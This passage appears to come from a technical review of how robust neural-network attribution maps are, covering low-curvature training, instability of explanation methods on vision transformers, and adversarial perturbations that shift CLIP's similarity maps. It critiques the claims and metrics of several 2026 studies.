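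Training can also build smoothing into the network. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) replaces ReLU with softplus, shifted so that an input of zero gives an output of zero, which prevents the build-up over layers. The network learns $\beta$ for each layer, with a penalty on large values. The map then describes the network that makes the predictions, rather than a smoothed copy that may compute something different. However, existing networks have to be retrained.

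*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) argues that a special penalty may be unnecessary. Ordinary training moves the weights in small random steps and can favour solutions where the loss is flat with respect to the weights. The paper connects this flatness to lower curvature with respect to the image, and reports more robust maps across several architectures, datasets and attribution methods with almost no extra computation.

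### Vision transformers and CLIP

The gains that Mehrpanah and colleagues found often don't extend to maps built from a transformer's attention weights. Softmax makes these weights add up to 1, which limits how spread out or concentrated they can be. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that these limits can block the gains. Replacing softmax attention with kernel-based attention restored them.

Measurements on transformers also vary widely between methods. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) gives each method an instability score, where lower is better. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.19 on a convolutional network and 17.18 on the transformer ViT-B/16. But on Swin-B, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, it was as stable as Grad-CAM. VarGrad scored 0.86 on one transformer and 73.5 on Swin-B.

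A few images with extreme values dominate these two high averages, so the typical map may be much steadier than they suggest. Medians would be more informative. *Does Explainability Transfer?* proposes that noise pushes image patches across the edges of Swin-B's windows. This is doubtful, because a patch's window depends on its position, and noise doesn't move patches.

Attention Rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, was the most stable method mentioned for ViT-B/16, with a score of 0.090, but its maps were nearly flat. A map that is the same grey for every picture would be perfectly stable and explain nothing, so a stability score is useful only alongside a test of faithfulness.

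Transformer attribution maps can be unstable even without an attacker. In ViT-L/16, a larger transformer than ViT-B/16, the regions selected before and after geometric changes such as flipping had an overlap of 0.15. Jiao and colleagues raised this to 0.23 through training, but most of the selected area still changed when the image was transformed.

Babadi and Karimipour (2026) found in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* that perturbations could move CLIP's attribution map without changing its answer. Their maps score each image patch by how similar its vector is to a text's vector. Across three CLIP transformers, the intersection over union of the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet and 0.56 to 0.61 on COCO, but 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs.

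These are moderate changes. Replacing just three of the ten highest cells in a map lowers the intersection over union of the two top-ten sets to 7/13, or 0.54. On ImageNet, the attack also changed the whole-image vectors. In two of the three models, the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after the attack was about 0.81, an angle of 36 degrees. The COCO results are cleaner evidence because the maps still changed even though the similarity was at least 0.95.

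Babadi and Karimipour describe such similarity maps as faithful, but CLIP's design gives a reason to doubt this. CLIP's answer comes from the class token, while the map comes from the patch tokens. An attacker can change the final patch tokens without changing the class token much. The experiment may therefore mainly show that these maps never directly explained the answer, rather than that an attack corrupted a good explanation.

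Researchers also differ in how they describe the maps of adversarially trained CLIP models. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that their class activation maps were smoother and less concentrated than those of ordinary CLIP. When an image contained misleading words, the maps of both kinds of model shifted towards the words. Adversarial training against small pixel changes evidently doesn't remove the models' reliance on text in images.

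Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026) instead found more concentrated maps after adversarial training in *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*. They trained a linear model to predict CLIP's image vector from a person's brain scan. They then covered parts of the picture the person had seen and measured how much the match between the predicted vector and CLIP's vector fell. Their results could differ from those in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* because their maps explain a different output and use a different method.

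The maps from robust models agreed little with those from ordinary CLIP. Bok and colleagues conclude that adversarial training changes which features the model relies on, which is plausible. But they compared different models on the same unaltered pictures, so the comparison doesn't show whether a robust model's map is harder to manipulate. Testing that would require a new attack on the robust model, with maps for the same text before and after.
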